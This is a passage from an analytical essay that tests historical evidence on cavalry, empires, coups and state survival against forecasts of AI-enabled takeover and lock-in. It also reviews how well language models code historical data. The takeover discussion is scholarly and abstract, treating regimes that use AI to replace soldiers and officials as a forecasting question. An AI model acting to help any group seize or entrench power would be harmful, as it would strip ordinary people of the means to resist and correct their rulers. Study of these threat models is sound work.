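Better records could also create part of an apparent trend. Turchin and colleagues found that distant regions came to share more types of weapon over time, but later societies also left more texts and pictures, so coders could confirm more of their weapons. A literate empire may get a higher MilTech score than a village partly because its scribes listed its equipment. The 2022 study allows for each polity's current size, which should reduce this bias but not remove it.

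Using MilTech as a proxy for the intensity of war has a similar weakness. The team could check the proxy only in polities with good records, and it may not work for the others.

Gaps in the evidence could reverse the result for limits on rulers. Councils, rights of appeal and customs for removing a bad chief seldom leave ruins, so they are likely to be coded "unknown" in societies without writing. Suppose ten such polities adopted cavalry and later became literate. Eight had councils before cavalry, but evidence survives for only two of these, so the other eight polities are coded "unknown". Afterwards five had councils, and texts show whether each of the ten had one. If "unknown" is counted as "absent", the number of polities with councils appears to rise from two to five, when it actually fell from eight to five.

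| Treatment of the unknowns | Councils before cavalry | Councils after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −30 points |
| Count as absent | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | +30 points |
| Leave out | 2 of 2 | 5 of 10 | −50 points |
| Fill in from all known cases | about 6.7 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −17 points |

In the last row, councils are present in seven of the 12 known cases, so imputation gives an estimate of about 4.7 councils among the eight unknowns. Counting unknown as absent makes cavalry appear to have spread power when it concentrated it. Leaving out the unknowns exaggerates the loss, and imputation understates it.

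The bias could also run the other way. If royal tombs and inscriptions are the main evidence from before cavalry, the early polities with known codes will mostly be those with strong kings, and it will be hard to see whether rule really narrowed later. A study of narrower rule would therefore need to report how many codes were unknown before and after the new weapon, and show that its result holds under different assumptions about the unknown codes.

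### Whether language models can code history

Many of the historians' complaints stem from a shortage of labour, which language models might relieve. In *Persuasively Wrong*, Zsambok (2026), a member of the Seshat team, describes data collection as a major bottleneck. Collaborators in Hong Kong employed more than 100 research assistants for years on a single archaeological database.

Hauser and colleagues turned Seshat's codes into multiple-choice questions and tested seven models on them in August 2024. Each question asked whether a feature was present, absent, inferred present or inferred absent in a given polity and period. The scores weight the four answers equally, so a model that always chose "present" would score 25 per cent. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46 per cent overall and 45.5 per cent on warfare.

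Those models are long obsolete, and the test measured recall rather than the ability to code from sources. It also didn't offer "unknown" as an answer, so it could not measure whether a model can identify missing evidence. The survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (June 2026) notes that researchers had not systematically tested dedicated reasoning models on historical and archaeological tasks. In *Benchmarking as Source Criticism*, Hutchinson (2026) compared five tests of historical ability and found that performance fell sharply as the questions moved from Western to global history and from multiple choice to open answers.

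Coding from a supplied text is closer to what Seshat's assistants do. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 567 descriptions of rituals from 73 cultures. It scored them by F1, which combines the share of reported features that were really there with the share of real features the model found, and equals 1 for perfect coding. On the larger of two sets of features, the best model reached 0.41, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.39. For most features, the study compared the models' answers with those of a single human coder. Newer models had replaced the ones tested by late 2026.

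Human coders rarely reported features that were absent but missed about half of those present, while most models reported too many. Human coders may therefore record "absent" too often even where a text survives, and switching to models could introduce the opposite bias. A database that mixed human and model codes could show a false change at the point where one replaced the other.

Newer models have done much better on modern political texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 applied expert-written codebooks. On one dataset, they agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another (about 0.44 versus 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) reports that models match or outperform human experts at coding politicians' lives when given well-chosen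 sources. Current models could probably match a research assistant when the source is good and the question is clear, such as whether an army used iron swords. Their performance on fragmentary or disputed evidence is largely untested.

Choosing the sources may be the harder part. The Seshat team has tried using models to gather data on coups, rebellions and similar events, an experience Reddish (2026) describes in *The Feverish Library*, subtitled "how (not) to do history with LLMs". For the economics paper *Deep Research on a Loop* (2026), Afonso, Galiani and colleagues had AI agents find sources and code tax rules for eight Latin American and Caribbean countries. The agents followed fixed rules for citing evidence and recorded every gap, at a cost comparable to a few hours of an assistant's time. The same method could help Seshat separate the unknowns that more reading could resolve from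 those where no evidence survives.

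## Whether the statistics show that weapons caused the change

Even exact dates for every cavalry force and every empire would show only which came first. To go further, the two Seshat studies of weapons use dynamic regression, which tests whether the present value of one variable improves a prediction of another's future value.

### What Granger causality means

If it does, the first variable "Granger-causes" the second. The term comes from the economist Clive Granger, who developed an idea of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. To apply the test to cavalry, a researcher fits an equation such as

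Size in the next century = a + b × Size now + c × Cavalry now + error

and checks whether the cavalry term makes the predictions better. The equation has to include present size. Otherwise cavalry might predict large states only because states that were already large had it. The researcher then swaps the two variables to see whether size also predicts later cavalry.

A variable can pass this test without causing what it predicts, because a hidden common cause can drive both. A falling barometer improves a storm forecast based on the weather so far, but a change in air pressure lies behind both the reading and the storm. The same can happen in history. Suppose that trade makes states grow and that horses have no effect. If a new trade route brings cavalry to a region after one century, and the wealth from trade produces a large state after two, the arrival of cavalry would still help predict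 the large state.

| Region | Trade route opens | Cavalry arrives | Large state appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 |
| B | Century 3 | Century 4 | Century 5 |
| C | Never | Never | Never |

A large state always appears one century after cavalry and never appears without it, so cavalry Granger-causes large states here despite having no effect on them. Adding trade to the equation might not reveal the mistake. Trade one century earlier predicts large states less well than cavalry does, because a large state never appears in the century right after a route's first. Trade two centuries earlier predicts them exactly as well as cavalry, so the data could not separate the two. Separating them would require a region with trade but no horses, or horses but no trade.

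Turchin and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2022 and wrote that the only solution is to gather data on as many possible causes as they can. They also explained why they had not used causal diagrams, in which a researcher draws the assumed causes as arrows and then uses data to estimate their strength. Such diagrams do not allow loops, so the team argued that they cannot represent two variables that cause each other. But a diagram can have a separate point for each variable in each century, which turns the loop into a chain. Drawing one would also have required the team to state which common causes it assumed did not exist.

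### Did large states bring the horses?

The team's main defence is that large states cannot have produced cavalry, since stateless people on the steppe invented it, and only once.

This is a good argument about the invention, but the regression uses the date when cavalry reached each region, and states could have influenced that date. A large state has more money and pasture for horses, and a rich one attracts mounted raiders. Some of the earliest clear pictures of organized cavalry are reliefs from the palaces of Assyrian kings. The 2021 finding that a polity's size does not predict its later military technology is evidence against such influence, but it concerns the score for 46 technologies, not cavalry alone.

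The defence also applies only to the cavalry half of IronCav, because iron smelting developed in and around Anatolia, close to some of the world's oldest states.

The statistics also do not rule out a common cause behind both the spread of cavalry and the growth of states. Cavalry spread along routes that carried many other things. Turchin and colleagues note in their 2021 study that contacts through Central Asia had earlier spread wheat, cattle, bronze-working and chariots across Eurasia. Closeness to the Silk Routes predicted military technology in that study and may also have helped states grow, but it is not among the 17 predictors in the 2022 study. The team did check for fixed differences between areas, such as fertile land, but that check cannot account for something that arrived along the same routes in the same centuries as cavalry.

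### How many separate events there were

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a statistical comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, who was chairing the meeting, objected that many of the societies might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common ancestor. If so, those societies were not separate pieces of evidence. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem.

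Correlation between cases can greatly reduce the effective size of a sample. For estimating an average, n cases with an average correlation of r between them are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent cases. Seshat's 35 areas would be equivalent to about eight independent ones if r were 0.1, and about three if it were 0.3.

The Persian conquests are an example of this problem in Seshat. In 500 BCE the Achaemenid Empire held seven of the 35 areas: Upper Egypt, Galilee, the Konya Plain in Turkey, Southern Mesopotamia, Susiana, Sogdiana in Central Asia and the Kachi Plain in Pakistan. The rise of one empire therefore appears in seven of Seshat's histories.

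The 2022 study includes two controls for such connections. One predicts an area's complexity partly from that of other areas a century earlier, giving distant areas less weight. The other does the same for areas with related languages, with a weight of 1 for the same language, 0.5 for a close relationship and 0.25 for the same language family. Both can detect gradual influence from neighbours, but they are less suited to a conquest that changes seven areas within a few decades, because the areas' complexity a century earlier does little to predict it.

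The team's other safeguards treat areas or regions as independent. The bootstrap accounts for similarities between successive centuries in the same place, but not for those between Susiana and Mesopotamia. When the team predicted each world region from the other nine, the nine still included neighbours that had shared in the same spread of cavalry.

The timing of the Eurasian empires is better evidence than their number. The Achaemenid Empire arose in the sixth century BCE, the Mauryan Empire of India in the fourth and the Qin Empire of China in the third, and Rome reached a comparable size about two centuries later. If states everywhere had been ready to grow in the first millennium BCE, these empires should have appeared at about the same time. The sequence fits Turchin's finding that each region's first huge empire appeared 300 to 400 years after cavalry did. But anything else that spread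 outward from western Asia, including the example of the Achaemenid Empire, could have produced a similar order.

The Americas provide a more independent test, because horses arrived there by sea more than two thousand years later. Turchin calls the rise of the Comanches a natural experiment. But this is only one success, and other Plains peoples also acquired horses. The Apaches had horses before the Comanches did, and later lost much of the southern Plains to them. A proper test would count every people who adopted horses, including those who never built anything like an empire.

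### Coins, alphabets and iron tools

Several other innovations spread through Eurasia in the same millennium as cavalry. Lydia, in western Anatolia, minted coins in the seventh century BCE, and coins made it easier to tax people and pay soldiers. Alphabets were easier to learn than older scripts, and the Persian Empire conducted much of its administration in Aramaic, which was written with an alphabet.

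The study controls for coinage fairly well. Its money score runs from 0 for no money to 6 for paper currency, with 4 for foreign coins and 5 for the polity's own coins. Coins also survive well in the ground, so their dates are comparatively reliable. If coinage had been the real cause, the money score should have predicted growth at least as well as IronCav did, but none of the best models included it.

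There is no such control for alphabets. The information score treats cuneiform, which has hundreds of signs, the same as an alphabet of 22 letters. China built an enormous empire without an alphabet, which is the best evidence against alphabets as the main cause.

Iron and horses also had peaceful uses. Iron axes cleared forests and iron ploughshares improved the soil, so the iron half of IronCav may partly measure farming. The study controls for crop yields, but it had to estimate them for most of the past, and errors in those estimates can cause part of the effect of crop yields to be attributed to other variables. Horses also carried messengers, as in the Persian kings' relays of mounted couriers, and faster news could help a ruler control distant provinces. Horses may therefore have contributed to empire partly by speeding communication, and neither study separates this effect from their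 military effect.

### The search through 131,072 models

A search through every combination of 17 predictors is likely to find some that fit by luck. The criterion the team used, AIC, keeps a useless predictor about 16 per cent of the time. Apart from the two measures of farming and the two of military technology, the study had 13 predictors and three outcomes, which makes 39 pairs. The team left out four of these because the predictor was part of the outcome or identical to it. If there were no real relationship in any of the remaining 35 pairs, and the predictors were unrelated to one another, about 5.5 should have entered the best models by chance, compared with the six that did.

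So the weak results for information, class, grain and religion are about what luck would produce, which agrees with the team's own view of them. MilTech's weak association with scale is no more convincing. But the number of predictor-outcome combinations tested is not a serious objection to the result for iron and cavalry. Its reported P value is below one in a million, and multiplying that by the number of combinations still gives less than one in ten thousand.

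Correcting for the number of models does not account for how IronCav became a candidate. The team included it because their earlier work on Eurasian empires had suggested that cavalry and iron mattered. They also compared the combined score with cavalry and iron separately to see which predicted best. Most of the test therefore relied on the same history that had suggested the hypothesis and helped shape the measure.

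### What the high R² values measure

The best models in the 2022 study have R² values of 0.89 to 0.92. These values alone are not strong support for the theory, because a forecast that nothing will change can do equally well. Suppose the standard deviation of Scale across polities is 1.5 and the typical change in a century is 0.45. Predicting that every polity will stay the same then gives an R² of 1 − 0.45²/1.5², or 0.91, without using any information about weapons or farming.

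Even the lower values of 0.58 to 0.71, from models without the terms for a society's own past, exaggerate how much the predictors explain, because most of the variables tend to rise over time. For example, the years since farming began increase by 100 every century in every farming area, so this predictor will correlate with anything that grows. In 1926 the statistician Udny Yule illustrated the problem with England's death rate and the share of marriages held in the Church of England, which had both been falling for decades and had a correlation of 0.95.

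A more informative figure would be how much better the model predicts than a forecast of no change, especially in the centuries when states grew or shrank sharply, which are the ones that matter for a theory of capability jumps.

### Weapons or war

Because the 2022 study uses MilTech as a proxy for the intensity of war, its MilTech results cannot show whether new weapons or war itself made states grow. War could have caused both the new weapons and the growth of states. Turchin and colleagues accept that weapons and war influence each other, but a single score cannot show how strongly each affects the other.

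Whether weapons or war cause polities to grow matters for the dominance claim. If weapons do, a polity that suddenly gains a better one should grow even if its neighbours are peaceful, whereas if war does, a threatened polity should grow even if it has no new weapon. China and Rome, which relied mainly on infantry against mounted enemies, fit the war explanation better.

IronCav is less ambiguous, but the theory behind it predicts empires both among riders and among their enemies, which makes it hard to refute within Eurasia. It also predicts that no megaempire will arise beyond the reach of cavalry. Turchin points out that Southeast Asia and northwestern Europe were too far from the steppe for cavalry armies to reach and had no megaempires before 1500, but the Incas are an important exception.

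Researchers could separate the two accounts by scoring each polity on its own cavalry and on its exposure to mounted enemies, then testing which score predicts growth.

### What archaeologists and historians objected to

When the 2022 study appeared, two outside researchers commented on it in *Science*, and Big Think later summarized their comments. William Taylor, an archaeologist at the University of Colorado Boulder, agreed that horses had changed societies but pointed out that archaeologists do not know when people began to ride them. Monique Borgerhoff Mulder, an anthropologist at the University of California, Davis, praised the quantitative approach but doubted that cavalry could explain empires that arose 300 to 400 years later.

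Taylor is right that the dates are unsettled. University of Colorado Boulder's *Rewriting the story of horse domestication* (2024) says that when and how horses were domesticated is still a mystery. Scientific American's *The Surprising New History of Horse Domestication* describes an older theory in which the Yamnaya, herders from the Black Sea steppe, tamed horses and spread rapidly across Eurasia on them. That theory would date riding to about 3000 BCE, some two thousand years before Turchin's date for cavalry. The genetic evidence he cites suggests that easily ridden horses became common only towards 2000 BCE.

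On either date, people rode for at least several centuries before cavalry transformed war. This weakens the regression less than it might seem to, because IronCav records mounted warfare rather than the first riders. Random errors in its dates would usually weaken an association rather than create one. A systematic error would be more serious. If archaeologists recognize cavalry mostly from the art and texts of large states, the data will overstate the connection between cavalry and large states.

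The delay that troubled Borgerhoff Mulder is compatible with the theory, since states might well need centuries to adapt, but it makes the cause harder to identify. In western Asia, the delay after the first cavalry lasted 300 to 400 years, and coins, alphabets and a new style of provincial government also arrived in that time.

Turchin told *Science* that most archaeologists oppose the warfare theory because they don't like to think that war could have positive effects. That may be true of some of them, but it does not answer either objection.

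More criticism came in 2026 in a set of reviews of Turchin's book. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos list Gary Feinman, the economist Oded Galor, and Nikolay Kradin, a specialist in nomadic societies, among those who question whether patterns across many polities support Turchin's causal conclusions. Feinman and Kradin had themselves coauthored both the 2021 and 2022 studies.

Kradin (2026), in *Cliodynamics and State Origins Theory*, compares Turchin's conclusions with the University of Pittsburgh's Chiefdom Datasets Project, a separate collection of evidence on early societies. He also considers the decimal system, by which steppe nomads organized their armies into tens, hundreds and thousands. This system was an advance in command rather than weaponry. If it contributed much to the nomads' power, statistics based on a score for the presence of horsemen would overstate the effect of the horse.

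Scheidel's essay is in the same set of reviews, but he says in a footnote that he is not commenting on the substance of the book. Apart from criticizing how Turchin handles the Incas, he writes about why historians and quantitative researchers ignore each other. As an editor of the ancient history journal *Historia*, he commissioned a survey to introduce historians to quantitative work. Nine of its 16 citations come from its two authors, from Turchin, from a paper by Whitehouse's team or from *Cliodynamics*, the field's journal.

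Scheidel blames both sides for historians' absence from this research. Many historians tell him that their profession doesn't make such comparisons, while Turchin's circle makes little effort to reach them. He hopes that AI will make the methods easier for historians to use. Their absence especially weakens the causal argument, because a regression cannot show why a ruler enlarged an army or annexed a province, whereas historians of individual states can sometimes find out whether mounted raids were the reason.

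### What the simulations add

A simulation offers a different kind of evidence, because researchers can specify how a cause works and check whether the result resembles history. Turchin, Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets built one for *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013). Its polities gained and lost "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions that help large groups cooperate. Military pressure spreading from the steppe helped polities with more of these traits grow at the expense of the rest.

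The team compared the results with a map of imperial density, which shows how much of the period from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE each part of Afro-Eurasia spent under large states. According to Bennett, the model accounted for up to 65 per cent of the variation on this map. But the model assumed that pressure began across the whole steppe in 1500 BCE, centuries too early. It also produced thousands of tiny, short-lived states that never existed.

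Bennett's earlier model gave the steppe no special role. It doubled the military efficiency of every farming state in 700 BCE, wherever the state was, and accounted for 60 per cent of the same variation, almost as much as the model built around the steppe. The locations of empires are only weak evidence for the cavalry theory, because much of the pattern may reflect where good farmland was and where the first states began.

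Bennett's 2022 simulation improves on both by having cavalry spread from one part of the steppe after 1000 BCE and nearby farming states grow stronger in response. Bennett reports that it substantially reproduces the number of states, how long they lasted, where they were, how fast they spread and how many people they contained. Scheidel is impressed that it does so with an "extremely parsimonious selection of parameters".

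That description is generous. Besides the historical events that Bennett supplied, the model has many fixed numbers. For example, warriors receive 5 per cent of the land's capacity to support people, a winning army loses 10 per cent of the warriors it sends while a losing army loses 80 per cent, and civil war breaks out when the warrior class reaches 85 per cent of its limit in any region. Some of these numbers come from the data that the model is supposed to reproduce. Bennett used historical population estimates and a map of large states to calculate that land under a large state supported three times as many people as other farmland. He then compared the simulation with the same population estimates and a version of the same map, so the match on population was partly built in.

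The most important number is s, the number of warriors one supply officer can support for every 100 km. In a simplified version of the rule, if s is 1, half of an army has to carry supplies for the first 100 km, and only 3 per cent of it can fight at 500 km. If s is 2, 13 per cent can fight at that distance. Raising s from 1 to 2 extends a state's reach by about 70 per cent, which nearly triples the area it can control.

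Bennett inferred from the growth of the empires themselves that s roughly doubled after 600 BCE. The simulation assumes that the threat from the steppe caused this increase. It shows that better supply could have produced the empires, but roads, coins or better officials could have raised s in the same places and centuries, with the same result. Bennett also took part in the 2021 and 2022 studies and used the team's data on the spread of cavalry, so his support for the theory is not fully independent.

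Researchers could test the assumption by estimating s from records of marches, rations and baggage trains instead of from the size of empires. If the cavalry theory is right, supply should have improved first in the states most exposed to the steppe, and before those states grew.

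## Whether slow and impermanent changes in the past can inform forecasts about AI

Better statistics might establish that cavalry caused empires to form, but that change took three or four centuries, and the empires later broke up. Forecasts of AI takeover describe a shift in power that happens within months or years and may then last. Whether the past can inform these forecasts depends on how fast power has ever shifted, how long anyone has kept it, and whether AI removes the old limits on both.

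### What a century between observations can hide

A short-lived regime may fall between two of Seshat's century marks. If a regime lasts L years, where L is less than 100, and is equally likely to begin at any point in a century, the chance that it holds power at a mark is L/100. England abolished its monarchy in 1649 and restored it in 1660. During those years, Oliver Cromwell used the army to expel Parliament and then ruled as Lord Protector. A series with one value per century would have an 11 per cent chance of including a republic that lasted 11 years. A series with values for 1600 and 1700 would show England as a kingdom at both dates.

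The Seshat team's separate Crisis Database gives dates for each period of turmoil. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) compares 168 of these crises. FJehn's *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (2024), which summarises an earlier version of the study, gives a median length of 22 years and a range from under a year to more than 200. A crisis of median length would have a 78 per cent chance of falling entirely between two century marks.

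About half of the crises involved a civil war, and about 5 per cent involved some kind of collapse. Most did not lead to reforms such as wider voting rights or major public works. Reforms followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of the others. Hoyer and colleagues found that the consequences varied greatly, did not correlate with one another and were largely unpredictable. After the Black Death, for example, workers in England gained rights and a larger share of wealth, while Egypt's elite mainly responded with repression. A sudden shock can therefore spread power in one state and concentrate it in another. But the database is a sample of crises, not of new weapons, so it cannot show how often a capability jump caused a crisis.

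### How Kamehameha conquered Hawaii

Kamehameha's conquest of Hawaii is one of the fastest well-dated cases outside the regressions. The table follows the accounts in the National Park Service's *Kamehameha the Great* and Weapons and Warfare.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1782 | The ruler of the island of Hawai'i dies, and his nephew Kamehameha fights the heir |
| 1786 | The island is still divided, and Kahekili of Maui controls most of the others |
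| 1790 | Kamehameha invades Maui with a ship's cannon and two foreign advisers and wins, but an attack at home forces him to return |
| 1791 | He becomes sole ruler of the island of Hawai'i after the death of his main rival there |
| 1795 | He conquers Maui, Molokai and Oahu |
| 1796 and 1804 | Bad weather and then an epidemic stop two invasions of Kauai |
| 1810 | Kauai's ruler accepts Kamehameha as overlord but continues to govern the island |

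Hawaii's unification took 32 years from Cook's arrival, but Western weapons mattered little for the first twelve. Kamehameha went from his first cannon to control of Oahu in about five years, far too fast for the regressions to detect. The last two islands, Kauai and Niihau, took another 15 years, and he never conquered them.

The National Park Service thinks Western technology probably accounted for much of Kamehameha I's success. Foreign trading ships stopped at the bay where he lived, so he could collect large quantities of firearms. At the decisive battle on Oahu he had 12,000 men, 1,200 war canoes and at least one cannon, according to the Punahou Bulletin's *Kamehameha I*.

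But his rivals also obtained guns and foreign help. Kahekili employed a foreign gunner and promised Oahu to an English captain, William Brown, in return for military aid. When Kahekili died in 1794, his son and his half-brother went to war. Brown's ships helped the son win by bombarding the half-brother's army. The son then killed Brown and tried to take the ships, but the crew regained control and put him ashore. Kamehameha attacked him the following year.

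*Warfare and state formation in Hawaii* (D'Arcy 2003) attributes much less of Kamehameha's success to the weapons. In this account, he won because his opponents went beyond what they could supply and were divided at crucial moments, and he then kept power by building coalitions and demilitarizing the islands. D'Arcy's *Transforming Hawai‘i* (2018) dates the islands' political and military transformation from 1770, eight years before Cook arrived.

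The order of events mostly supports D'Arcy. Kamehameha probably had more guns than his enemies, but both sides had them, so a database that recorded only whether firearms were present would code both sides the same. The war between Kahekili's heirs destroyed one potential enemy and weakened the other before Kamehameha attacked. The case still fits the claim about dominance, but as an example of a modest lead over divided rivals. It also partly supports the claim about narrower rule, since one king replaced several independent chiefs, though he needed allies and left Kauai's ruler in place. The monarchy was absolute for only 30 years after unification, and it fell in 1893.

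### How horses changed the southern Plains

The Comanches' rise took longer. *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads* (Hämäläinen, 2021) reports that Spanish settlers in New Mexico had kept most horses out of Native American hands until 1680, when the Pueblo peoples drove the settlers out and seized the herds. Horses then spread quickly through trade and raiding. *The Comanche Empire* (Hämäläinen, 2008) recounts that Spanish officials noted the Comanches' arrival on the southern grasslands in 1706 and thought it a minor event. By the 1730s, the Comanches had begun pushing onto the Plains in force. By 1763 they dominated about a quarter of a million square miles, and their power peaked in the early nineteenth century.

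Horses alone do not explain this, because the Apaches, whom the Comanches displaced, rode too. Many Apaches hunted on horseback and farmed beside rivers, so they depended on the valleys the Comanches wanted for their herds. The Comanches hunted bison full time, which fed a rapidly growing population. Hämäläinen puts their numbers at up to 15,000 in the 1760s and perhaps 40,000 by the late eighteenth century. They were also allied with the Utes until the middle of the century.

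At first they were short of guns and suffered heavy losses to better-armed enemies. They solved this by trading horses for weapons and by dealing with each Spanish colony separately. They raided Texas while trading peacefully with New Mexico, and accepted gifts from both. Their raiders usually left ranches enough animals to rebuild their herds.

The Comanches became somewhat more centralized after they had won their territory. They had lived in as many as 200 bands, each led jointly by a chief and a council of adult men. From the 1770s these bands joined into three divisions, with elected head chiefs and councils that decided by consensus. A capability jump therefore brought the Comanches dominance over their neighbours without rule by a small group.

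Cortés took two years to capture the Aztec capital, Kamehameha's advance took five years, and the Comanches' expansion took roughly thirty. These cases show that large shifts in power can happen within a generation, but they don't show how a much faster shift, such as one over months, would go.

### Usurpers and murdered kings

Seshat's list of power transitions is its most relevant part for studying coups, because it dates successions by year and tags the violent or irregular ones. Theodahad's replacement of Amalasuintha, queen of the Ostrogoths in Italy, in 535 has four tags: overthrow, struggle within the elite, foreign invasion and assassination of the predecessor. Franklin Roosevelt's replacement of Herbert Hoover in 1933 has no tags.

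There seems to be no published analysis of this list yet. Researchers could use it to test whether rulers who depend on one armed group tend to lose power to it, by checking whether military revolts became more common after a state acquired a standing army or an elite cavalry. But a failed coup produces no transition, so two successful coups out of two attempts would look the same as two out of twenty. According to Reddish, the team has tried to collect uprisings, rebellions and coups with language models, and that data might supply some of the missing failures. Seshat's pages on Hawaii, one of which covers 1650 to 1777, still list power transitions as "Coding in Progress".

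The University of Cambridge reports that the criminologist Manuel Eisner traced the deaths of 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. Violent deaths, including accidents and deaths in battle, made up 22 per cent of the total, and murders alone made up 15 per cent. A monarch's risk of being murdered was about 1 per cent for each year of rule. The most common motive was to take the throne, and the killers were often close to the ruler. In 969, the wife and chief general of the Byzantine emperor Nikephoros II killed him in his bedroom, and the general became emperor.

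This supports the premise that rulers have had to fear the people around them. It also suggests that perfectly loyal guards would not have prevented most of these monarchs' deaths, since 85 per cent died in some other way, most of them peacefully.

The murder of rulers became rare after the sixteenth century. Eisner suggests that stronger legal systems came to govern the transfer of power, and that the doctrine of divine right made deposing a king a sacrilege. Succession from father to son also reduced conflict over who would rule next and lengthened reigns. These changes made rulers safer without any new weapon.

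A ruler's loss of power is also a poor sign that rule by a few people has ended. Most of the murderers Eisner studied wanted to become king, not to abolish the monarchy. In the nearly 75 years after the Second World War, only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies changed the regime, and more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy. A test of persistence therefore has to measure separately how long a ruler, a ruling group and rule by a few people last.

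### How the risk of ending changes with a state's age

*The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), by Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues including Luke Kemp, examines whether states become more fragile as they age. According to Resilience, the sample is 324 states between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE, which the team compiled from other databases and an encyclopedia of empires.

The team used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study death. For each age, it measures the hazard, or risk of ending, as the share of states surviving to that age that ended soon afterwards. If states ended only through bad luck, the hazard would be the same at every age. In adult humans, the risk of death roughly doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

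For states, the risk rose over the first 200 years and then levelled off. *The vulnerability of aging states* gives this levelling off as the reason some states could survive for millennia. The next table uses invented risks to show how much it matters. The yearly risk starts at 0.2 per cent and climbs steadily to 0.6 per cent at age 200. It then either stays there or keeps climbing at the same rate.

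| Age in years | Surviving if the risk levels off | Surviving if it continues to rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 74% |
| 200 | 45% | 45% |
| 400 | 14% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.0006% |

Out of 324 states, about one would reach its thousandth year in the first case, and almost certainly none in the second.

This pattern counts against one part of the lock-in argument. MacAskill's scenario requires a regime's yearly risk of losing power to fall as the regime ages. Premodern states became less secure over their first two centuries and, on average, no safer after that. If past rulers used their time in power to entrench themselves, other changes more than cancelled the effect.

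The result is stronger than it first appears, because averaging across many states tends to make risk appear to fall with age. Suppose half of all states are fragile, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, and half are robust, with a risk of 0.2 per cent. The average risk starts at 0.6 per cent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have ended, and the average has dropped to about 0.33 per cent, although no individual state has become safer. The real data show a rise despite this effect, which might also explain why the risk then levelled off.

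A state that lasted five years is less likely to get into an encyclopedia than one that lasted 200, so the data probably understate the risk of ending for very young states. That could create part of the early rise in risk. According to Resilience, the team found similar results with 291 polities from Seshat. But Seshat limits each entry to three centuries, which splits long-lived states into phases. Unless researchers rejoin those phases, the limit would itself make the risk appear to climb.

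The Crisis Database only weakly supports the idea that polities age. FJehn notes that crises were slightly more severe in the second half of a polity's life, a much weaker trend than the one in Scheffer's study.

Scheffer's coauthor Timothy Kohler thinks droughts and other disasters are often only triggers that bring down societies that are already weak. According to the University of Exeter's news page on the study, some past societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process". This matters for lock-in because a state that reinvents itself to survive has not preserved its original arrangement of power or values.

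### Why the end of past empires is weak evidence against lock-in

The fact that every past empire ended or changed beyond recognition is weak evidence that an AI-enabled one would too. By Bayes' rule, evidence should change the odds between two theories only to the extent that one predicted it better. One theory is that AI could make a regime permanent, though nothing earlier could, and another is that nothing can. Both predict that every empire before AI would eventually end, so the fact that they did does not change the odds between them.

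Researchers could apply survival analysis to Seshat's coded data to test the broader theory that better tools of control lengthen a regime's life. If the theory is right, states with written records, full-time officials or fast couriers should have had a lower risk of ending than similar states without them. A positive result would support the direction of MacAskill's argument, but it could not show that this risk can fall almost to zero.

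The record also shows that a permanent regime would have to remove many causes of failure. Scheffer and colleagues mention conquest, coups, earthquakes and droughts. Suppose a state has a constant yearly risk of failure of 0.6 per cent, and half of it comes from coups and disputes over succession. Loyal machines and an ageless ruler might eliminate that half, which would raise the state's expected remaining life from about 167 years to about 333, still far from permanent. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the state would need a yearly risk of about 0.007 per cent, so it would have to remove nearly all the other causes too.

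MacAskill answers that a regime with no foreign rivals would face no conquest, and that one with advanced technology could survive natural disasters. The first claim depends on one regime becoming dominant, so evidence against dominance would also weaken the case for lock-in, unless defence became so much easier than attack that several states could each last indefinitely.

### Whether AI lies outside the range of the data

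Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whom every past ruler needed. If so, researchers would have to extrapolate any relationship they found in historical data beyond the range of those data.

Two equations can agree closely within the range of the data and differ greatly outside it. Suppose a study scores shared power from 0 to 1 and finds that the score rises with the proportion of the population needed to fight. In the invented figures below, one equation is a straight line and the other is a curve that passes through zero.

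| Share of population needed | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.00 |

No plausible historical dataset could distinguish the straight line from the curve between 5 and 15 per cent. Yet if a ruler needed nobody, the straight line predicts that some shared power would survive, while the curve predicts that none would. More cases from the same range would not settle which is right, so researchers would need cases much closer to zero.

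The Seshat equation for the size of polities has a similar limit. Its score for iron and cavalry runs from 0 to 2, and the data give no basis for scoring AI. If AI counted as a third step and farming conditions stayed the same, the equation would predict a typical polity of about 5.5 million people, which is smaller than Denmark's population. The prediction is meaningless because the equation describes farming societies whose armies moved no faster than a horse.

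Those who expect the past to remain a guide can reply that rivalry does not depend on who does the fighting. States will still try to copy whatever gives a competitor an advantage, and the victims of a takeover will still have a reason to resist. This reply is strongest on dominance, because several states using AI would still be rivals, and weakest on narrower rule, because a population that cannot withhold its labour may have no way to resist.

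### Automation and the conditions for democracy

Modern democracies provide some cases closer to the forecasts. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?*, a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's 2026 conference, reviews why democracies arose and why they lasted, and considers whether automation would remove each cause. It focuses on democracies that elites chose to create rather than those that began with a revolution.

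| Proposed cause | Historical evidence | Likely effect of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Growth that reduced inequality | Democracy and wealth strongly correlate, but the direction is disputed | More growth, with more of the gains going to owners of data and computing power |
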